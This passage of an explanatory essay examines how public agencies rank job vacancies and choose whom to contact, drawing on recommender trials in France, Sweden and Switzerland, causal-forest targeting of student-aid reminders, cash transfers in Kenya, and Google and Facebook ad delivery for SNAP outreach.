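The jobseeker applies if this is positive. The costs matter more when p is low. At p = 0.02 it takes about fifty applications to get one hire, so the job has to be good enough to repay fifty rounds of form-filling. For every p there is therefore a lowest value at which a job is worth applying for. Write Δ for how far the job exceeds that value for a typical person of this type, and ε for the individual's own taste, which the service can't see. Apart from a constant that is the same for every vacancy,

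gain from applying = p × (Δ + ε)

So the person applies whenever Δ + ε is above zero. The benefit of showing them the vacancy is the average of p × (Δ + ε), counting cases where they don't apply as zero.

To calculate that average, the researchers assume that tastes follow a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve with slightly heavier tails than the normal one. If σ measures how widely tastes vary, the probability of an application is

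a = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

Now imagine that the job becomes slightly better for everyone. People gain from the improvement only in the cases where they apply, so the average of Δ + ε (with the zeros included) rises at the rate a. Adding up these small rises along the logistic curve gives σ × log(1 + e^(Δ/σ)), where log is the natural logarithm. Since 1 − a equals 1 / (1 + e^(Δ/σ)), that average is the same as σ × [−log(1 − a)]. The factor σ doesn't affect the order of the vacancies, so it can go, which leaves

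welfare score = p × [−log(1 − a)]

Both inputs are ordinary predictions. A team can estimate a from the people who saw a vacancy and p from those who applied for it, although the estimate of p rests only on people who chose to apply. The formula equals p × a × m, where m = −log(1 − a) / a. The product p × a is the chance that showing the vacancy leads to a hire, and m reflects how much an applicant typically stands to gain. m is close to 1 when a is close to zero, and rises to 1.05 when a is 0.10 and to 1.53 when a is 0.60, because a job that most people would apply for tends to be well above the minimum for those who do.

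### Two pairs of vacancies

The invented vacancies below show how the rankings can disagree.

| Vacancy | p (hire if applied) | a (application if shown) | p × a | Welfare score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receptionist, famous hotel | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.0020 | 0.0021 |
| Receptionist, dental practice | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.0030 | 0.0031 |
| Day shift near home | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.030 | 0.046 |
| Night shift across town | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.032 | 0.039 |

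A system that ranks by predicted applications puts the hotel above the dental practice because people are twice as likely to apply to the hotel. But an applicant is three times as likely to get the job at the dental practice, and its welfare score is almost 50% higher. In this pair, a team could correct the mistake by ranking by predicted hires (p × a) instead, which would also put the dental practice first.

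It couldn't do so for the two shifts. The night shift is slightly more likely to end in a hire, with a p × a of 0.032 against 0.030, but the day shift has the higher welfare score. People apply for the day shift so readily that the average applicant must like it a good deal, and a count of hires doesn't measure that. A service judged on the number of people it places would therefore steer this jobseeker to the night shift.

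The jobseekers in this model make no mistakes, since they know their chances and what they like, and apply exactly when it is worthwhile. Their applications are still a poor guide to the best ranking, because a yes-or-no decision doesn't show how much they would gain. Kleinberg et al. are mostly concerned with a different source of error, in which people do things they would rather not have done. The welfare score doesn't correct for this, so if jobseekers apply to a famous hotel on impulse, the formula counts those applications as evidence that they would like working there.

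### Two experiments in France

The French team tested these ideas with the public employment service in the Auvergne-Rhône-Alpes region. In each of two experiments, the service sent registered jobseekers a single email inviting them to look at ten recommended vacancies, chosen by a randomly assigned algorithm. The first experiment, in March 2022, invited 102,314 people and enrolled the 18,947 who opened the list. The second, in June 2023, invited 150,000 and enrolled 30,973. Every participant got recommendations, so the experiments can compare the algorithms with each other but not with offering no recommendations.

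The first experiment started from two systems that the researchers hadn't designed with the theory in mind. One compares each vacancy with the search criteria that the jobseeker gave at registration. It imitates the service's matching tool, in which occupation and skills each carry about a third of the weight, travel distance a tenth and the desired wage less than that. The other is a neural network trained on past hires to rank the job that each person got above other vacancies. Their rankings rarely matched. Among jobseekers in transport and logistics, with 18,873 vacancies to choose from, the vacancy that the neural network ranked first came on average 2,027th in the ranking by search criteria.

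Three further versions mixed the two by keeping only the vacancies that the hire predictor ranked highly, then ordering those by search criteria. The version that kept the top half got the most clicks, with a click rate 0.64 percentage points above the 4.2% for search criteria alone. Jobseekers also rated its vacancies highest, though the average was still below 4.5 out of ten. They applied to about 0.5% of the vacancies shown, and only three people in the whole experiment got a job that it had recommended.

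For the second experiment, the team built new systems. One predicts applications, and another predicts hires using inputs that include the search criteria and the predicted probability of applying, which brings it closer to the welfare score. Both roughly doubled the application rate achieved by search criteria alone and raised the click rate by more than a percentage point.

Hires were again too rare to tell the systems apart reliably. The list based on search criteria led to about 0.4 hires per 10,000 recommendations. Mixing the new hire predictor with the search criteria led to about one more hire per 10,000 than the search criteria alone, a difference that barely reached the weakest conventional level of significance. None of the other systems differed detectably from the search criteria. The researchers estimate that comparing algorithms on hires alone would take samples several orders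 of magnitude larger, so they relied on clicks and applications as early stand-ins, together with a calculated welfare score.

To calculate it, they used half of the participants to estimate p and a for each recommended vacancy, and the other half to compare the systems. They also worked out which ten vacancies each person would have seen if the service had ranked all available vacancies by the welfare score.

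| What the system ranks by | Estimated chance of applying | Estimated chance of a hire after applying | Welfare score, as a share of the best list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search criteria | 0.25% | 0.43% | 24% |
| Past hires (decision trees) | 0.49% | 1.14% | 61% |
| Past hires (neural network) | 0.44% | 1.38% | 63% |
| New hire predictor mixed with search criteria | 0.55% | 1.54% | 73% |
| Predicted applications | 0.68% | 1.36% | 83% |
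| New hire predictor | 0.60% | 1.87% | 91% |
| Best list under the model | 0.66% | 1.94% | 100% |

The system that predicts applications gets the most applications, but fewer of them are likely to succeed, which lowers its welfare score. It still reaches 83% of the best possible score, and *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get* calls the gap between behaviour-based and welfare-based ranking "quantitatively modest". It also beats both systems that predict past hires without information about applications. Hiring is closer to the goal than applying, but that is little help if the model predicts hires badly, and hires are hard to predict without knowing what people are willing to apply for. The decision trees and the neural network trained on past hires scored almost the same, so the type of model made little difference.

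### How far to trust the modest gap

Part of the explanation is that the jobseekers applied for fewer than one in a hundred of the vacancies they saw. At rates this low, the factor m is very close to 1. If a is 0.0066, for example, m is 1.003. The welfare score and the chance of a hire then give nearly the same ranking, and the problem with the two shifts almost disappears. An employment service in this position could rank by p × a and lose very little.

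Ranking by applications would lose more where people apply readily, perhaps on a site with one-click applications or in an office where jobseekers fear losing their benefits if they ignore a caseworker's suggestion. In the second case, an application is also weaker evidence of what the person wants. The researchers warn that the gap could be much larger where recommendations strongly affect whether people apply. The problem with the hotel and the dental practice appears wherever the most attractive vacancies are also the hardest to get, whether or not application rates are high, so a ranking by applications could do much worse in a market with a few very popular employers.

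The percentages in the table also depend on the model in a way that favours two of the systems. The predicted-applications score was the strongest predictor the researchers had for a, and the new hire predictor was the only statistically significant one for p. Much of the welfare measure therefore came from the same two systems that it later ranked first and second. Splitting the sample protects against chance patterns in the data, but it does not remove this advantage. In the raw counts, the new hire predictor produced no more hires than the search criteria did, and the largest increase came from the mixture ranked third on welfare. With so few hires this could easily be chance, but it means that the hire counts do not directly confirm the welfare ranking.

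The experiments support the model's assumptions about behaviour. The team pooled almost half a million recommendations and used the random assignment of algorithms to separate cause from coincidence. They found that people applied more often when a job fitted their criteria and when they had a better chance of getting it, so jobseekers evidently care about both. This doesn't establish that tastes follow the logistic curve, which determines the size of m, or that people who apply for a job would be glad to have it.

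### Trials that measured employment

Sweden's public employment service tested a job recommender built only from clicks, described in *How can AI improve search and matching?* (Le Barbanchon, Hensvik and Rathelot, 2023). The system records how often each person has clicked on each job advert, then represents each person and each vacancy by 128 numbers, which a computer tunes until people who clicked on the same adverts have similar numbers. It recommends the vacancies whose numbers fit the person best, leaving out any they have already seen. In effect, it shows people what others with similar clicks have looked at. Under the usual reading of European data protection law, the service could use clicks for day-to-day recommendations but not the richer information in its registers.

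Such a system raised employment slightly in a large trial, which suggests that clicks are at least some evidence of benefit. The trial covered 1.9 million users and 605,000 vacancies, and a random draw decided which users saw recommendations and which vacancies could appear in them. According to the 2023 draft, users with recommendations had about 0.7% higher employment in the six months after they first saw them. *How can traditional AI improve search and matching?*, by Le Barbanchon, Hensvik and Rathelot, reports 0.6% for the same trial in its abstract. If 500 people in every thousand would have had jobs anyway, about three more did. That is a small effect, but the system costs little to run for each extra user, and the gains were larger for unemployed and less educated people.

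The users' clicks on recommended vacancies rose by 44%, but their total clicks rose by only 0.4%, because they looked at other vacancies slightly less. A company might have considered the system a great success or dropped it, depending on which figure it used. Neither figure is much evidence of what happened to employment.

Le Barbanchon and colleagues also found that recommending a vacancy raised applications to it by 9%. If the extra applications had succeeded as often as the ones people were already sending, employment at the recommended workplaces would have risen by 3.1%, but it rose by only about 2%. Most of the difference arose because the extra applications went to jobs that were harder for these people to get. An agency that counted applications and assumed the usual success rate would have overestimated the benefit by about half.

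The French platform La Bonne Boîte uses administrative records to predict which firms will hire in a given occupation, whether or not they have advertised, and suggests that jobseekers contact them. *Encouraging and Directing Job Search* (2022) reports an experiment with about 1.2 million jobseekers, some of whom received emails that recommended the platform and particular firms. Its headline result is a 2% rise in job finding among women, but the more detailed figures in the same summary give a rise of about 1.5% (0.26 percentage points on a base of 17.43%). Men were hired more often at the recommended firms and less often elsewhere, with no significant change overall.

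*The Potential of Recommender Systems for Directing Job Search* (Behaghel, Dromundo and colleagues, 2024), a later paper on the platform, analyses about 800,000 jobseekers and highlights a different result, a 1% rise in job finding for short-term contracts. Because the group or outcome with the clearest effect changes from one analysis to the next, it is safer to conclude that the emails had some small positive effect than to say who benefited.

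The paper is more informative about why the effect was small. An application to a recommended firm was 2.7 times as likely to succeed as an application to the average firm on the platform. In terms of the welfare score, La Bonne Boîte had found vacancies with a high p. But jobseekers applied to only about 7% of the firms recommended to them, and the emails had raised that figure by only one percentage point. About one in 143 of the extra applications led to a job. The system predicted well which firms were hiring, but jobseekers did not act on most of its recommendations, which is the opposite failure from sending everyone to the famous hotel.

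Bob Emploi, a website created by a French non-profit in partnership with the employment service, had no effect on employment, according to its evaluators (Aix-Marseille School of Economics [AMSE], 2022). The site gave jobseekers personalised advice on which sectors and places to search in, broke the search into steps and sent encouraging messages. More than 200,000 recently registered jobseekers took part in the trial, and the researchers followed them through official records for 18 months. The trial was large enough that a worthwhile effect on employment would probably have shown up. Users didn't search for longer or apply for more jobs. They were somewhat more likely to say they felt supported, so the site would have looked better in a satisfaction survey than it did in the employment records.

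We can't infer much from this result about how to rank vacancies, because Bob Emploi didn't list any. The evaluators suggest that advice about sectors may be too general to act on, and that sites that connect people to actual openings could do better. The Swedish and French results fit that suggestion, but the programmes differed in so many ways that it remains a guess.

Another way around the inversion problem is to measure what matters about a person directly. Bächli, Lalive and Pellizzari (2025), in *Helping jobseekers with recommendations based on skill profiles or past experience*, tried this with just over 1,250 jobseekers in the canton of Zurich. Everyone took an assessment of twelve skills and traits, such as inductive reasoning and tolerance of stress. One group was then recommended occupations that suited their results, a second was recommended occupations similar to their last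 job, and a control group got no recommendations. A last job is past behaviour and can mislead in the same way as a click, since some people were in the wrong job to begin with.

On average, neither kind of advice had a statistically significant effect on finding work, but the skill-based advice helped people who had been badly matched to their previous job and had little experience in it. This makes sense, because past behaviour should be the worst guide for these people, but the finding comes from one subgroup of a small trial. The assessment also takes time, unlike logging clicks, and it measures what people can do more than what they want.

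### When many people get the same recommendation

Engagement systems work out each user's ranking separately. This is harmless for videos and posts, because a million people can watch the same video without interfering with each other, but a job usually goes to one person. An employment service that adopts the software will also rank vacancies for each jobseeker separately. The result can be congestion, in which the system sends so many people to the same vacancy that each has less chance of getting it.

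Suppose ten similar jobseekers could each apply for one of two vacancies. Based on past applications, the system estimates a 20% chance of success at the first and 15% at the second. If it ranks the vacancies for each person separately, all ten see the first at the top and apply for it. Only one gets the job, so each person's real chance was 10%, lower than the 15% estimated for the second vacancy, which received no applicants. If the service had sent five people to each, two would have found work. Each ranking was correct given the past data, but the estimates became wrong when everyone followed them at once. The welfare score has the same weakness, because it treats p as fixed however many people see the vacancy. The French experiments with the score deliberately left out this congestion.

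Congestion can also distort an evaluation. Suppose 20 in every 100 jobseekers would find work without any recommendations. The service gives recommendations to half of them, and that half takes two jobs per hundred people from the other half. Comparing 22 with 18 then shows a gain of four, although total employment hasn't changed. To check for such displacement, Le Barbanchon and colleagues kept some local labour markets out of the Swedish trial entirely. Vacancies the system never recommended got about as many clicks in the markets with recommendations as in those without, and the firms that had posted them employed about as many people. The researchers also looked at jobseekers without recommendations, who were 1.5% less likely to end up working at a vacancy the system could recommend to others than at one it couldn't, a small loss. But firms whose vacancies the system could recommend did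 not hire significantly more, so it isn't clear where the additional employment came from.

Evidence from Denmark is less reassuring. Behaghel and colleagues note that when Altmann and colleagues tested online job advice there, it substantially helped recipients but considerably displaced others once most jobseekers in a local market were getting it. Sweden's system may have avoided this because its recommendations differed from person to person and barely changed the total number of clicks. A pilot with a few thousand users can't establish whether a service that plans to reach everyone would displace other jobseekers.

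The designers of the La Bonne Boîte experiment dealt with congestion before sending any emails. They built a model of each local labour market that included how many people each firm was likely to hire, how much a jobseeker loses by changing occupation, and how quickly extra applications to the same firm stop producing extra hires. They then chose the probability of recommending each firm to each person to maximise the total expected number of hires. *Encouraging and Directing Job Search* estimates that moving some people's search out of crowded occupations helped those who stayed, and that the added competition elsewhere cancelled only part of the benefit. Few people followed the recommendations, so the later paper could test the firm-level part of the model only roughly, but success rates appeared to fall as a firm received more applications.

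A service that spreads people out in this way no longer shows everyone their best vacancy first. In the example with ten jobseekers, five have to see the second vacancy first. They lose nothing if all ten would otherwise apply for the same job, but when one job is clearly better than the other, the service has to decide who sees it first.

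## Choosing whom to reach: the likely, the cheap and those who gain

A job recommender can send a list to every registered jobseeker at almost no extra cost. A programme that pays for nurses, phone calls or adverts can reach only some of the people it hopes to help, so it has to rank them. Teams with a background in engagement systems tend to rank people by predicted response, which is how likely each person is to act after being contacted. Teams that buy adverts tend to look for the lowest cost per conversion, where a conversion is the action an advertiser counts as success after a click, such as a submitted application. Neither number measures the treatment effect, which is the difference between a person's outcome with contact and without it.

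### One budget and two groups

In an invented example, two groups of 200 people qualify for a benefit but haven't enrolled. In group A, 80% will enrol without any contact and 82% with it. In group B, 20% will enrol without contact and 35% with it. A call to someone in group B costs twice as much, perhaps because it needs an interpreter. The agency has €200 to spend.

| | Call group A | Call group B |
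|---|---|---|
| Cost of a call | €1 | €2 |
| People called | 200 | 100 |
| Enrolments among them | 164 | 35 |
| Enrolments that would have happened anyway | 160 | 20 |
| Added enrolments | 4 | 15 |
| Cost per conversion | €1.22 | €5.71 |
| Cost per added enrolment | €50.00 | €13.33 |

A response model selects group A, where 82% of the people called will enrol. The cost per conversion in group A is also less than a quarter of that in group B. But a call raises enrolment by only 2 percentage points in group A, compared with 15 in group B, so the agency would get almost four times as many extra enrolments by spending the money on group B.

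The two costs are related in a simple way:

cost per added enrolment = cost per conversion ÷ share of conversions that the contact caused

That share is about 2% (2/82) in group A and 43% (15/35) in group B. If it were the same for everyone, an agency could safely rank people by cost per conversion. The agency's records can't be used to check this, because they show who enrolled after a call but not who would have enrolled without one.

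Click predictors mostly avoid this problem because nobody can click on an advert without seeing it. The click rate without the advert is zero, so the probability of a click is also the effect of showing the advert on clicks. The two differ when the outcome can happen without the contact, as enrolling in a benefit or finding a job can. A team that predicts enrolments instead of clicks, but still ranks people by predicted probability, is no longer ranking them by the effect of contacting them. The Indian health-call programme partly avoids this by choosing mothers according to the expected gain in listening from a call.

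### Why the estimate needs an experiment

Write Y(1) for a person's outcome with contact and Y(0) for the same person's outcome without it. For people with characteristics x, such as a certain age and exam record,

treatment effect at x = average of Y(1) − Y(0) among people with characteristics x

An agency either contacts a person or doesn't, so it never sees both outcomes for anyone. Comparing people it has contacted with people it hasn't is a poor substitute, because staff had reasons for choosing whom to contact. Suppose a college sends reminders only to students who have visited its financial aid office. Of these, 60% renew their aid, compared with 30% of other students. The reminders may account for only 3 points of that 30-point gap, because students who visit the office are better organised and 57% of them might have renewed anyway. Adjusting for age and grades won't correct for this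 unless they capture whatever made the students visit.

If the college tosses a coin for each student instead, the students it contacts and those it leaves alone will be alike on average, including in ways that nobody recorded. Then

treatment effect at x = average outcome of contacted people at x − average outcome of uncontacted people at x

With two large groups, that subtraction is enough. With dozens of characteristics, hardly any two people are alike, so researchers often use a causal forest. Each tree in the forest divides a random sample of the people in the trial into subsets, choosing the divisions that make the estimated effect differ most between subsets. After building thousands of trees, the program estimates the effect for a new person by comparing contacted and uncontacted people who often fall into the same subset as that person. It uses different people to choose the divisions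 and to measure the effects, because using the same people for both would make chance patterns look like real differences.

Effects are much harder to estimate than outcomes. In a subgroup of 400 people of whom about 40% renew, the renewal rate has a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of 2.4 percentage points. If the college contacts half of the 400, the difference in renewal rates between the halves has a standard error of 4.9 points, nearly as large as the effect of a good reminder campaign. For targeting, a team needs to compare the effects in two such subgroups, and the difference between those effects has a standard error of 6.9 points.

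A trial can also test a targeting rule that nobody has used yet. The researcher keeps two kinds of people: those whom the rule would contact and the trial did contact, and those whom the rule would leave alone and the trial did leave alone. In a trial with equal chances, each of them then counts double, to stand in for the people left out. In general,

expected outcome under the rule = average of Y × [rT/p + (1 − r)(1 − T)/(1 − p)]

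Here r is 1 if the rule selects the person for contact and 0 if not, T is 1 if the person was contacted in the trial and 0 if not, and p is the chance of contact in the trial. Agencies that have already run an ordinary trial can therefore compare several rankings without sending another message.

### Student-aid reminders in New York

Students in the US have to renew their application for federal financial aid every year. In 2017 and 2018, the City University of New York and ideas42, a non-profit that applies behavioural science, ran trials with more than 53,000 community-college students who hadn't yet renewed. Students in the control groups got the college's usual emails. The others also got a series of texts and emails that told them, for example, where to find free help or that many people finish the form within half an hour. The messages raised the share who renewed by the June deadline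 from 37% to 43% in 2017 and from 38% to 50% in 2018.

In *Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (2023), Athey, Keleher and Spiess asked which students the colleges should have contacted in 2017 if they could have contacted only half. For each way of ranking students, they compared the gain from contacting the half it selected with the gain from contacting everyone.

| Which half gets the reminders | Share of the full gain |
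|---|---|
| The students least likely to renew without a reminder | Less than a third |
| A random half | Half |
| The students with the largest effects, estimated by a causal forest | 68% |
| The students with the largest effects, estimated by a simple model of predicted renewal | About 75% |

Contacting the students least likely to renew first did worse than choosing students at random. Yet many welfare agencies would choose this ranking, because these students seem to need the most help and because a team can build it from old records without a trial. Contacting the students *most* likely to renew first performed well, and even beat the causal forest when the colleges could contact a large share of students. So a team that reused its response model from an engagement system would have done better here than one that put the students most at risk first.

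But it would have done so by luck. The people unlikely to enrol gained most in the invented example and least in New York, so neither habit is a reliable guide to the effect. Businesses as well as public agencies can make the mistake of ranking people by risk. Athey and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Ascarza of a company trying to keep its customers, in which targeting those most likely to leave performed considerably worse than targeting by estimated effects.

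The likely explanation is that a text message is a weak prompt, which works on students who are already close to renewing. Some of the students had dropped out during the year, and reminders had less effect on them. Sorting students by whether they were still enrolled separated strong responses from weak ones about as well as the causal forest's estimates did. Stronger help, such as an adviser who fills in the form with the student, might work best on different people, but the trials didn't test any.

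The simple model that did best has two steps. A standard prediction program first estimates p, each student's chance of renewing without a reminder, using only the control group. The model then assumes that a reminder raises everyone's log-odds by the same amount, β:

log(p / (1 − p)) becomes log(p / (1 − p)) + β

A fixed step in log-odds changes a probability most when it starts near 50%. If β is 0.3, a reminder raises a 5% chance to 6.6%, a 50% chance to 57.4% and a 95% chance to 96.2%. The model therefore ranks students with middling chances first. Since only 37% of the control group renewed on time, many of the students ranked as "likely" were probably close to even odds, which would help explain why that ranking also worked.

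The simple model estimates only a few numbers from the whole trial, including one for the effect of a reminder, while the causal forest estimates separate effects for many kinds of student. With effects this small and noisy, the simple model made fewer mistakes, but the forest did better in simulations where effects varied much more between students. The forest's estimates were better for ranking students than for predicting the size of effects. When it predicted a one-point difference in effect between two students, the real difference averaged only 0.55 to 0.79 of a point, depending on the year and the data used.

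These trials measured renewal by a non-binding deadline, so some of the gain may have come from students who would have renewed later. Texts cost very little, so few colleges would save money by sending fewer of them. The ranking is more useful for finding students for whom reminders do little, so that the college can try something else.

### Cash transfers in Kenya

In New York, the students least likely to renew gained least from a reminder, but a college might not mind helping the others first. The choice is more painful when the poorest people gain least from an anti-poverty programme. Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2022) studied this choice in *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation*, using a trial in 653 villages in western Kenya. The charity GiveDirectly gave about $1,000 to every household with a thatched roof in randomly chosen villages. The money came in three instalments and equalled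 about nine months of an average household's spending.

The researchers used 16 facts about each of 4,749 eligible households, such as its size and main possessions, to predict how much each person in the household would consume without the transfer and how much the transfer would raise the household's total consumption. They then compared the half of households that would be poorest without the transfer to the half that would gain most from it, though a household could be in both. Without the transfer, consumption per person was 45% lower in the poorest half than in the half that gained most, but the transfer's effect on consumption was 64% larger in the half that gained most.

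Household size was the best predictor of both how much a household gained from the money and how well off it would have been without it, and larger households did better on both. Households with middle-aged heads were more likely to be among those gaining most, while those with young or old heads were more likely to be among the poorest. Households that had applied for a loan in the past year also gained more, which suggests that some already had a use for the money and no other way to pay for it.

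The charity's best choice depends on how much it values a gain to someone poorer. Suppose one person lives on $200 a year and would gain $50 from a transfer, while another lives on $400 and would gain $90. A charity that counts every dollar equally will help the second person, but one that counts percentage gains will help the first, whose income would rise by 25% rather than 22.5%. Haushofer and colleagues repeated this kind of calculation for the real households, using preferences that ranged from no extra concern for the poor to strong concern. In the 2022 version of their paper, the best allocation always included at least as many of the households that gained most as of the poorest households. The published version, *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation* (2025), concludes that ranking by poverty alone isn't attractive unless the planner's preferences are "extremely redistributive".

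The finding also depends on which outcome is measured. There was some evidence that poorer households gained more on an index of food security, built from questions such as how often family members had skipped meals. The researchers think this is partly because every household got the same sum, so larger households had less per person, and the index behaves like a per-person measure. The trade-off reappeared when they looked at each household's total food consumption. An agency that hasn't decided whether it is counting households or people could reach either conclusion from the same trial.

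The households that gain most differ between countries. Abay, Abdelfattah and colleagues (2025), in *Can digital cash transfers serve those in active conflict?*, found that transfers in Sudan seemed to help poorer households less, as in Kenya, but also seemed to help larger households less. They measured food insecurity and well-being, so the same arithmetic may partly explain this. In Rwanda, *Cash versus Kind* (2021) compared cash with a child nutrition programme and found that the households that did better with cash on one outcome were mostly not those that did better on another. Targeting by effect there would help an agency with a single narrow goal but add only modestly to broader welfare. Kenya was more favourable to such targeting because the same households tended to gain in consumption, assets and income.

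The choice of method mattered in Kenya too. Ordinary regression and the lasso, a common refinement of it, selected groups that were slightly poorer than the causal forest's but gained much less, because both methods wrongly predicted large gains for them. In New York, a simple model had done better than the forest. No method is best in every setting, so a team has to compare methods on people whose data it didn't use to build the models.

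A small effect can reflect the help offered as much as the person receiving it. *Mind the Gap* (2023), a study of reminders in the US food assistance programme, raises the concern that worse-off groups may benefit more from the programme itself but respond less to a light reminder, because paperwork and other obstacles stand in their way. An agency that ranked people by their response to the reminder would put these groups last. It could instead offer them more intensive help or change how it arranges interviews. Even with reminders alone, the study estimates that careful targeting would improve average outcomes in each group if the budget covered at least a quarter of the population. Haushofer and colleagues similarly suggest that a government might give cash to those who gain most and use other programmes to remove whatever keeps the poorest from benefiting.

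### Buying applicants from Google

A college or charity that contacts people directly controls its own contact list. When a public body buys adverts, the platform's software selects who sees them, and the buyer chooses only the target the software optimises for.

GetCalFresh, a website run by the non-profit Code for America, helps Californians apply for the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), the US programme formerly known as food stamps. It finds many applicants through adverts next to Google searches such as "how to apply for food stamps". In San Diego County, about 23% of adults below the poverty line mainly speak Spanish at home, but under Google's default settings only about 7% of the site's conversions came from Spanish speakers.

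Koenecke, Giannella and colleagues (2023), in *Popular Support for Balancing Equity and Efficiency in Resource Allocation*, measured the difference in cost. In autumn 2020 they ran one campaign in English and one in Spanish, alternating every four hours so that the charity wouldn't bid against itself. A conversion cost 3.8 times as much in the Spanish campaign when they told Google to get as many conversions as possible for the budget, and 1.4 times as much when they set a target price per conversion. The most obvious reason is that fewer people search for these terms in Spanish. Google's software may also score the quality of Spanish adverts inaccurately or set too high a minimum price for them, but outsiders can't check this.

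The charity had about $400 a day to spend in the county. The researchers expected 36 English-speaking and 3 Spanish-speaking applicants a day if all of it went to the English campaign, and 7 and 13 if it all went to the Spanish campaign. (Some people search in one language and fill in the form in the other.) To reach the 23% benchmark, the charity would have to spend about 42% of the budget on the Spanish campaign, which would bring in roughly 24 English speakers and 7 Spanish speakers a day. Compared with spending everything on the English campaign, it would gain 4 Spanish-speaking applicants a day and lose 12 English-speaking ones, a net loss of about a fifth of its applicants.

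To find out whether the public would accept such a trade, the researchers recruited 2,000 Republicans and Democrats online, and 1,532 passed the attention and comprehension checks. Each person compared six ways of dividing the budget, two at a time. Only a minority in each party preferred the division that produced the most applicants: 26% of Democrats and 46% of Republicans when the cost difference was smaller, and 27% and 48% when it was larger. Democrats most often chose the division closest to 23%.

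The answer changed when the researchers asked people to choose between one Spanish-speaking applicant and either three or six English-speaking ones. Most people in both parties then chose the larger number. The researchers reasonably argue that choosing between whole budgets is closer to the real decision, but the support they found clearly depends on people seeing the group totals. The budgets also involved giving up fewer English speakers for each Spanish speaker than the question about individuals did. The study describes the larger cost difference as six to one, but the daily totals above imply about three to one.

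Only 626 of the 1,532 people surveyed judged the cost differences the researchers had measured. The rest judged invented ones, including some in which English speakers cost more to reach. The survey also left out people who belonged to neither party, and the researchers couldn't afford to run it in Spanish or recruit SNAP recipients specifically. Despite these weaknesses, GetCalFresh changed its Google budget to bring the Spanish-speaking share close to the 23% benchmark.

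The experiment and the survey both used conversions per dollar as the measure of efficiency, which counts people who would have applied anyway. If Spanish speakers are less likely to find the programme by another route, reaching them sacrifices less efficiency than this measure suggests. At 3.8 times the cost per conversion, the Spanish adverts would still be the cheaper way to add an applicant if, say, 80% of the people they brought in would not have applied otherwise, compared with 20% for the English adverts. At 1.4 times the cost, they would be cheaper if the shares were 30% and 20%. The paper gives some reason to expect a difference, since application instructions are often in English by default and some families fear that using SNAP could affect relatives who aren't citizens. Nobody has measured this difference, but the apparent trade-off between efficiency and fairness may partly result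 from counting all conversions instead of only additional applicants.

### When the software favours men or women

*Into the Unknown* (Corpus and Koenecke, 2026) studies a US state agency that advertised a website offering information, advice and grants to people starting businesses. Women had been underrepresented among the state's business owners, and the agency wanted its adverts to reach men and women equally. A marketing company ran two Google campaigns for the agency from April to November 2024. Both used the same adverts, search terms and daily budget of $65, but the company told Google to maximise clicks in one and conversions in the other. A conversion here meant a further click on certain links within the site.

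Among people whose gender Google had inferred, men accounted for 55.0% of views and 56.3% of spending in the campaign set to maximise clicks. Changing that one setting to maximise conversions lowered their share of views to 48.6%. Men clicked on the adverts more often, while women were slightly more likely to convert, so each campaign was shown more to the group more likely to take the action it was set to maximise. Competition between advertisers could also contribute, and the researchers can't separate the causes because Google doesn't show how it decides who sees an advert.

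The agency can correct the balance by replacing one campaign with separate campaigns for men and women and deciding how much to spend on each. But Google can't infer the gender of some users, and it doesn't let advertisers target this "unknown" group separately, so this split leaves them out. A public body may most want to reach these people, because users who leave few traces online tend to have lower incomes, and non-binary people are also more likely to have no gender label.

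Corpus and Koenecke worked around this by alternating between two pairs of campaigns for six weeks in early 2025. One pair had a campaign for women and another for men and unknown users. The other pair grouped the unknown users with the women. Men and women got equal budgets. The table gives the male share in each arrangement, excluding unknown users.

| Audience of each campaign | Spending, maximising clicks | Views, maximising clicks | Views, maximising conversions |
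|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone (the original campaign) | 56.3% | 55.0% | 48.6% |
| Men or women only | 49.9% | 52.2% | 52.6% |
| Men or women, plus unknown users | 53.2% | 54.7% | 49.4% |

With unknown users included, the split hardly changed who saw the adverts that maximised clicks. The male share fell from 55.0% to 54.7%, which is well within the margin of error. Scaled up to the original campaign, that change would mean about 400 more women, compared with more than 4,000 if the agency excluded unknown users. Including unknown users worked better in the other campaign, where it brought the male share to 49.4%, while excluding them pushed it past equality to 52.6%.

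Equal budgets didn't produce equal numbers of views because women cost more to reach. When the click-maximising campaigns each targeted only men or only women, men accounted for 49.9% of the spending but 52.2% of the views, so a view by a woman cost about 10% more. To reach both equally at those prices, the agency would have needed to spend about 52% of the money on women. Prices change with how a campaign targets people, so it would also have to keep adjusting the split.

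The remedy also costs money. The cost per thousand views was lowest in the original campaigns, higher in those that included unknown users, and highest in those aimed only at men or only at women. An agency that can't afford the stricter split may reasonably include unknown users, but it should expect a weaker correction. The cost comparison is rough because the new campaigns ran at a different time of year, for six weeks instead of 31, and Google's software needs time to learn how to run a new campaign.

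Nobody knows what share of the unknown users are men. Corpus and Koenecke simulated several possibilities and found that the split usually still brought delivery closer to equality, but the male share rose if most of the unknown users were men. Google's labels for the other users can also be wrong.

An employment service may not be able to use this remedy, because platforms bar US advertisers from targeting adverts for jobs, housing or credit by gender. Meta, which owns Facebook, has its own system for evening out the delivery of such adverts across age, gender and race. According to the research that Corpus and Koenecke review, this system raises costs considerably without giving the advertiser much control. It wouldn't help GetCalFresh with language, which it doesn't adjust for. Non-profits that use Google's free advertising grants also face a limit of $2 per click, which can shut out the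 groups who are more expensive to reach.

The state agency had trouble even discovering the imbalance. The marketing company held the data, kept no documentation and supplied figures only when the agency asked for them. The agency has since specified what data future contractors must provide.

### Enrolments credited to an advert

Before its next Facebook campaign, Code for America compared the audiences it had already tried. Adverts shown to people who had nearly finished a SNAP application cost $1.27 per application. This approach, known as retargeting, has also worked for online shops, which show adverts to people who have left goods in a shopping basket. Adverts shown to "look-alike" audiences, whom Facebook selects for their resemblance to an existing group, cost $1.76 per application. Based on cost per application, people with an unfinished application were the obvious choice.

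Rogers (2024), in *Retargeting Social Media Outreach for SNAP Take-up*, tested that choice in Los Angeles. The trial included 16,510 people who appeared to qualify for SNAP and had nearly completed the GetCalFresh form but hadn't signed it. From late November 2021 to early February 2022, Rogers targeted a random 11,810 of them with adverts on Facebook and Instagram and used the other 4,700 as control groups. Some adverts gave the size of the benefit or mentioned healthy food, and another said people could use the benefit privately by ordering groceries online. Rogers then checked county records to see who had enrolled.

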